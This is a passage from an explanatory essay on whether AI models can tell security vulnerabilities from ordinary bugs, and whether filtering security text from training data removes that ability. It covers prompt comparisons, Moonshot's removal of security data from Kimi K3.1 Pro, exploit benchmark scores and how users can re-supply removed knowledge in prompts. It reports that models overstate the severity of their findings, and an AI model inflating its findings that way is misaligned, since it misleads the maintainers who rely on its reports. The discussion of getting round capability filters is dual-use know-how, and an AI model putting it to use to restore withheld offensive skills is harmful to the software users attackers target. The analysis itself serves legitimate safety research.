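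Mistakes about severity are the hardest to separate from differences of opinion. Galea Curmi and Wilde report that, according to maintainers, models typically overstate how serious their findings are. One reason is that neither a model nor a human expert can tell from source code alone whether a firewall, a login system or a limit on the number of requests protects the program.

Security knowledge does help with some judgements of severity. In June, curl's developers fixed three problems caused by a dot at the end of a host name. Stenberg described them in another post on daniel.haxx.se. In one, curl treated a numerical address such as `192.168.0.1.` as a name and applied the wrong rule for checking certificates. In another, two dots at the end caused errors in the code that tracks which sites require encryption. In the third, a site at `example.co.uk.` could set a cookie (a small piece of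 data that a site stores with its visitors) for everything under `co.uk.`. Curl normally refuses such cookies because they would let one site interfere with unrelated ones.

Stenberg mentions a CVE number only for the cookie problem. A programmer could trace the stray dot through all three pieces of code and still not know which case deserved one. To judge that, the programmer would also have to understand what certificates, encryption rules and cookies protect, and what an attacker would gain by bypassing each.

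Stenberg's account of the November batch doesn't group the 36 ordinary bugs by reason for rejection, so it doesn't show how many rejections came from a lack of security knowledge. The conference slides attribute the general problem to weak understanding of "security context", which could mean knowledge of attacks, knowledge of curl or both.

### What happens when a model gets more security guidance

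Galea Curmi and Wilde also compared a short prompt with a long one. The short prompt was just a request for security vulnerabilities. The long one included instructions to think like an attacker, definitions of severity, a table of about 27 types of vulnerability, common ways to bypass login checks and advice on avoiding false alarms. The results table gives averages over two runs.

| Model | Vulnerabilities found, short → long prompt | False security reports | Ordinary bugs found |
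|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80 → 86.5 | 10% → 6.5% | 25.5 → 26 |
| Composer-2.5 | 72.5 → 91.5 | 18.4% → 11.2% | 34.5 → 32.5 |
| GLM-5.1 | 30.5 → 71.5 | 13.3% → 28.4% | 17 → 51 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 13 → 21 | 32.3% → 20.8% | 2.5 → 1.5 |

GPT-5.5, the strongest of the four models, improved only slightly, which suggests that the prompt's advice gave it little new information. Composer-2.5 and Gemma-4-31B found more vulnerabilities and made fewer false reports, but did not find more ordinary bugs. This is consistent with the advice improving their security judgement in particular.

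GLM-5.1, by contrast, found more than twice as many vulnerabilities with the long prompt, but also three times as many ordinary bugs, and its rate of false reports doubled. The prompt seems to have made it search harder in general, and the cost of a run rose from about $13 to $71. Composer's cost tripled, so some of its improvement may also come from extra work. Each model was run only twice, and results could shift by a third between runs, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

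Dahiya and colleagues tried training instead of prompting. Their company trained an open model further on examples of finding, sorting and fixing vulnerabilities. It wrongly flagged 9.7% of the benign functions, compared with at least 15% for the general-purpose models. It also had the highest F1 score, 0.873, against 0.833 for Codex 5.3, the best of the general-purpose models. But the company had trained it to answer "benign" when unsure, so its lower false alarm rate may partly reflect caution rather than better knowledge. The researchers blame the other models' false alarms on security training data that contains too many vulnerable examples. If they are right, adding examples of harmless code that looks dangerous should help those models more than adding descriptions of attacks.

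## Would filtering security text from training data remove the distinction?

Developers who worry about misuse have tried to keep security text out of a model's training data with a *corpus filter*, which removes documents on a chosen subject. But a filter can only remove what it can find, and security advisories are just one of the places where a model can learn to tell a vulnerability from an ordinary bug.

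### Five kinds of knowledge

A reader who classifies the 16-byte routine uses up to five kinds of knowledge. The last two columns of the table are estimates.

| Kind of knowledge | Where it appears | Could a filter isolate it? | What ordinary coding would lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program semantics | Language manuals, source code, textbooks, bug reports | No | Nearly everything |
| The idea that input may be hostile | Input checks, code comments, framework manuals, any writing about theft or fraud | Only in small part | Some checks on input and access |
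| Named flaw classes, such as SQL injection | The CWE catalogue, advisories and secure-coding guides, but also framework manuals and release notes | Mostly, with some damage to manuals | The reasons behind many safe habits |
| Exploit techniques, such as replacing a return address | Exploit write-ups, hacking tutorials, conference talks | Largely | Little, except for judging severity |
| A project's own threat model | Security policies, project documentation, mailing lists | Yes, but users can supply it again | The ability to dismiss harmless reports |

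Filtering would have to leave program semantics in the training data because a coding model needs it. The rule that unsigned subtraction wraps around in C explains one of Lacombe and Bardin's overflows, and also explains why a loop counter might never reach its end.

The idea of hostile input is almost as hard to remove. A comment warning programmers not to trust a length field doesn't describe an attack, and a model can learn the same habit from a parser that checks every length. It can also learn from news reports, novels and a bank's advice to its customers that strangers lie and steal.

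A filter can find named flaw classes more easily, because the CWE catalogue and the advisories use fixed names and numbers. But much of the practical advice is in ordinary manuals. For example, Python's documentation for the `random` module includes a short warning against using it for security. A filter that works on whole documents must either keep the warning or drop the whole page, in which case the model learns less about `random`.

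Programmers also fix vulnerabilities without calling them vulnerabilities. They might describe a change that adds the missing length check only as a fix for a crash on long packets. The Linux kernel's CVE team usually assigns a CVE number after the fix is released, so the change need not mention security. A filter would probably keep such a change, and the model would still be trained on the faulty code alongside the correction.

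Exploit techniques are probably the easiest to separate, because few programmers need to know how to arrange memory so that their data lands in a freed record. But a model without this knowledge would have trouble ranking memory errors, such as Lacombe and Bardin's two overflows.

Threat models use the vocabulary of attacks throughout, so a filter would probably remove them, even though much of their content explains what is *not* a vulnerability. A language model trained without them might report more harmless bugs as dangerous. Users can easily fix this by putting the threat model in the prompt, as the kernel developers already recommend.

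### What a filter would catch

Removing security text requires identifying it first, which Suryanto, Naseer and colleagues (2026) did in *RedSage* to collect such text. They trained a classifier to recognise security writing and ran it on FineWeb, a collection of web pages with about 15 trillion tokens (words or parts of words). It picked out about 125 million documents containing 89.8 billion tokens, or 0.6% of the total. Removing that much would hardly shrink a training set. Source code would need a separate filter, since a classifier trained on web pages may not recognise a security fix.

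The same researchers also put together a smaller collection by hand, which includes MITRE's frameworks and hacking tutorials, but also Linux manuals and short guides to command-line tools. More than half of its tokens (78.9 million of 149.8 million) come from material on command-line tools. Ovadia, Ben Zaken and colleagues (2026), in *MiST*, likewise included documentation for cloud services, operating systems and browsers when they built a security model. A filter that removed everything these two groups considered useful for security would also remove manuals that system administrators use every day.

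A cruder filter can remove far more. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered out biology text related to weapons. Their stronger filter dropped every document containing at least two terms from a list, which removed 8.42% of the documents in the main training set. For the last stage of training, they also tried a gentler version, in which a classifier reviewed the flagged documents and kept those it judged harmless. This reduced the share removed at that stage from 9.36% to 4.96%.

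A word list would probably work less well for security, because programmers use the same words for harmless things. "Dependency injection" is a common way to connect the parts of a program. A "stack overflow" is often just the result of a function calling itself too many times, and Stack Overflow is a website where programmers answer each other's questions.

### The Kimi K3.1 Pro comparison

Moonshot AI has compared versions of one model with and without security data. Its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* calls K3.1 Pro a "post-trained version of Kimi K3". Much of the extra training was reinforcement learning across hundreds of subject areas, with the model attempting tasks and receiving rewards for success.

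The model became steadily better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities as its training grew. According to Maier, Moonshot traced the improvement to security-related content in the general data for *mid-training*, a stage between a model's initial training and its final tuning, and to a set of security tasks in its reinforcement learning. Moonshot removed both from the training of the version it released and kept the general coding tasks.

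The company then tested both versions on recently disclosed vulnerabilities in software such as the Linux kernel and Node.js, with the usual defences switched on. Each version received the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and had three attempts at each task to make the program run arbitrary code. Constantin gives scores for two other models on the same test.

| Model | Tasks solved |
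|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the data removal | 90.5% |

The removal cost 9.5 percentage points, which doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. Allowing three attempts also hides part of the difference. If all tasks were equally hard and the attempts were independent, a model that solves a share *s* of the tasks within three attempts would succeed on a single attempt with probability

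1 − ∛(1 − *s*).

That gives about 54% for the unfiltered version and 43% for the released one. Real tasks vary in difficulty, so these figures are rough.

Even so, training without the security data produced 83% of the improvement over K3. The released model scored 47.7 points above K3, and the unfiltered version scored 57.2 points above it. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that the company's stated aim was to avoid extending "the absolute frontier of cyber capability" with open weights, which is a narrower goal than making a model that knows nothing about attacks.

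The comparison is limited evidence about whether a model can tell vulnerabilities from ordinary bugs. Every task in the test contains a real vulnerability, and the hint helps the model get started. The model never has to decide whether a bug is a vulnerability, so a model that treated every bug as one would lose no points. *ExploitGym*, a benchmark built from 898 real vulnerabilities, has the same limitation, because it gives the model an input that already triggers the flaw. Its list of required skills includes reasoning about memory layout, adapting to what happens while the program runs, and sustaining progress over a long task, but not recognizing which bugs are vulnerabilities.

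A model can also be good at finding flaws but fail to exploit them. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* describes runs in which K3 showed skills in vulnerability research but never reached a validated security impact. A filter might therefore weaken one ability and leave the other largely intact.

The removal also came after K3's initial training, and nothing indicates that Moonshot had filtered security writing out of the initial training data. If that data resembled FineWeb, it included tens of billions of tokens on security.

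However, reading about attacks was evidently not enough to teach K3 to carry them out. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, used the ExploitBench benchmark to measure how far K3 could get in exploiting 41 vulnerabilities in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. The stages range from reproducing a crash to running arbitrary code. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, K3 reached the final stage on none of the 41, while the most capable proprietary models reached it on an average of 20 with their safeguards off. K3.1 Pro's later success on Moonshot's own test may mean that general coding practice is enough for writing exploits, or that the practice taught the model to use what it had read about attacks during its initial training.

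The comparison can't separate the effect of reading from that of practice either, because Moonshot removed documents and exercises together. It also doesn't show whether the released model writes less secure code. K3.1 Pro still codes well after the removal, scoring 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of practical coding tasks, ahead of GPT-6 Astra's 58.2%. But Wu and colleagues found that agents can write working code that is insecure.

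### Facts given back in the prompt

O'Brien and colleagues filtered the data used for initial training. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens of text, and varied only the filtering. They then tested the models with questions about biology that is harmless in itself but related to weapons.

On questions where a model had to judge each answer without seeing the alternatives, the filtered models did no better than chance. The researchers saw no loss of ability in unrelated subjects. The missing knowledge was also hard to restore, even with up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text that had been removed. Methods that suppress knowledge after training usually fail within a few hundred steps of such training.

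But the filtered models could still understand and reason about the missing biology facts when the prompt included them. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered well when the abstract was in the prompt.

O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge found in a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies such as producing toxic text. If they are right, filtering would probably work well on exploit techniques and named flaw classes, but poorly on the habit of distrusting input.

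The comparison with biology is imperfect because a model can find some flaws by reasoning about the code in front of it. It can't deduce which mutations appeared in a particular experiment, so it must have read the answer somewhere. But a model that has never read about buffer overflows can still work out that 255 bytes don't fit in a 16-byte buffer, and what the extra bytes overwrite. Predictable session tokens are closer to the biology case, because although a model could in principle derive the weakness from the source code of the Mersenne Twister, it would first have to suspect that there was one.

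The models were also small, and O'Brien and colleagues tested them with quizzes, not long tasks. The result may not hold for a large model that can run programs and check its guesses.

### What more security text adds

If security writing were the main source of the ability, adding more of it should help. Suryanto and colleagues further trained Qwen3-8B-Base, an open model from Alibaba, on 11.7 billion tokens of web text selected for security, with some general text mixed in, and on their hand-picked material. Accuracy on their own security quiz rose only from 84.2% to 85.1%, and the average over nine other security tests rose from 80.8% to 84.6%.

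The largest gain was in matching CVE descriptions to the right CWE type, where the score rose from 63.5% to 78.4%. The web text alone raised it to just 67.6%, whereas the hand-picked material alone raised it to 78.6%. Knowledge of named flaw classes therefore seems to be concentrated in fairly few reference works, which would make it easier to filter out. The test also measures labelling, and a model can learn that a description belongs under CWE-787 without getting any better at noticing the flaw in a program.

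These small gains don't show that removing security text would have little effect. Qwen3-8B-Base had already trained on 36 trillion tokens. If 0.6% of them were about security, as in FineWeb, it had already seen more than 200 billion security tokens, and the new web text added only about 5% more. A model could gain little from that addition and still do much worse if it had never seen any security text.

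Ovadia and colleagues rewrote security documents as textbook chapters, questions and conversations, trained two Qwen models on the result, and compared them with Qwen's own versions. Their tests included one on code, which used pairs from PrimeVul. Each pair contains a vulnerable function and its corrected version, and a model scores only if it classifies both correctly.

| Test | 8-billion-parameter model | 32-billion-parameter model |
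|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions on threats | 58.2% → 78.9% | 68.4% → 82.2% |
| Matching CVE descriptions to CWE types | 53.5% → 74.1% | 65.9% → 76.4% |
| Code pairs, immediate answer | 2% → 14% | 4% → 10% |
| Code pairs, after step-by-step reasoning | 13% → 18% | 16% → 17% |

The models gained 10 to 21 points on the knowledge tests and 1 to 12 points on the code pairs. The best score on the pairs is still below the 25% expected from guessing each answer independently at random. A score of 2% means that the model almost always gave both functions the same answer or got them the wrong way round. Part of the gain on the pairs may come from giving both functions the same answer less often.

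Security text had a clearer benefit when the researchers trained the models further on labelled PrimeVul functions. Models that had already trained on security text improved much more than the original Qwen models. That text may have taught them concepts that made the examples easier to learn from. But the security training material also included some vulnerable and patched code from public records, so the improvement can't be attributed to prose about attacks alone. And PrimeVul, like most vulnerability benchmarks, doesn't test whether a model can tell a dangerous bug from a harmless one.

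### Skills that came with general training

Claude Mythos, whose review of curl produced few mislabelled bugs, is the best-known example of a model that became good at security without special training. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, Anthropic did not train it on security-related tasks, and its skills came from training in coding, reasoning and autonomous behaviour.

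This is good evidence that a model can learn to find and exploit flaws without specific security training. It is weaker evidence about filtering, because a model that never practised security tasks may still have read millions of pages about security. Moonshot also found security content in data it had collected for general purposes, so a developer can try to avoid security training and still provide some.

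Deliberate training can also improve a model's ability to find security flaws. The Chinese company Z.ai added data and exercises to GLM-5.3's training that rewarded the model for finding them, and its skill increased with more training. The two cases show different routes to similar abilities, but neither shows what a model could do if its training data contained nothing about attacks.

### Separate features inside a model

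Another approach is to look for the distinction inside a model. Interpretability researchers can break a model's internal activity into *features*, patterns that become active when the model processes a recognisable subject. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Anthropic, 2024) describes one feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that responded to errors in code and another that responded to security vulnerabilities. When researchers strengthened the vulnerability feature, the model wrote code with a buffer overflow. The feature also responded to pictures of people getting past security measures, so it wasn't tied to the wording of advisories.

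Two features are some evidence that the model treated insecure code as more than faulty code, but they don't show that it distinguished the two correctly. The vulnerability feature might respond to code that often accompanies vulnerabilities, such as risky C functions, regardless of who controls the input. If the feature were equally active whether the 16-byte routine read a network packet or a compiled-in table, it would be detecting the weakness rather than the vulnerability.

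Researchers also can't tell from a feature which data produced it, because they extract features from a finished model and different training sets can lead to the same feature. Claude 3 Sonnet could have formed the vulnerability feature from exploit write-ups, or from code comments, compiler warnings and stories about burglars. Deleting the write-ups might remove the feature, weaken it or leave it unchanged. To find out, researchers would have to train one model with the write-ups and one without, and look for the feature in both.

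O'Brien and colleagues note that little research has examined what ignorance looks like inside a model. They published their filtered and unfiltered models partly so that others could study this, but those models differ in their knowledge of biology, not security.

### Why the distinction might survive

A model trained without security advisories would still learn from networking manuals that `recv` returns data from another machine, from C manuals that nothing limits the length byte to 16, and from everyday writing that some people would like to damage or rob a company. It could infer from these facts that a stranger can crash the server, even if the term "buffer overflow" never appeared in its training data.

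A capable model can also look up or test what it doesn't remember. It can run a sanitizer, send a program strange input and see what happens, or read the project's threat model. If the model lacks a list of flaw types, a user can paste one into the prompt, and the biology experiment suggests that the model would understand it. Galea Curmi and Wilde's long prompt, which contained such a list, helped some of the weaker models.

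Filtering would probably have to be very thorough to keep a model from learning the distinction, because every repaired length check and every manual that explains how to escape a quotation mark would give the model another chance to learn it.

### Why it might fade

Someone who could work out that a piece of code is insecure may still not think to check it. The reviewers in Braz and colleagues' study missed the unchecked quantity far more often than the well-known SQL injection. Named flaw classes seem to serve as a list of things to check. If asked, a model without that list might correctly explain why an invoice page is insecure, yet leave out the ownership check when it writes the page itself.

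A filtered model could also learn a safe habit without learning the reason for it. Python has a function, `hmac.compare_digest`, that compares two secrets without revealing through its timing where they differ. The filtered training data would still include programs that call this function. But without any text explaining timing leaks, the model might replace the call with a simpler comparison while tidying up the code.

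Moonshot's result can also support this side. Removing security data only from the later training doubled the failure rate on exploit tasks. Filtering the initial training too might have a larger effect, especially on judgements that depend on facts rather than practice.

Filtering might also harm ordinary developers more than it hinders attackers who exploit known flaws. These attackers can give the model a public description of the flaw, which plays the same role as the hint in Moonshot's test, so they could still get much of what they need. Someone who asks for a login page usually gives the model no hint about what could go wrong, and could end up with less secure code. Filtering would be more of an obstacle to attackers looking for unknown flaws, because they have no description to supply.

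O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company with private model weights could filter the training data and then offer the missing knowledge only to trusted users. This is plausible for exploit techniques, which few people need, but less practical for the rules that prevent SQL injection and predictable session tokens, which everyone who builds a website needs.
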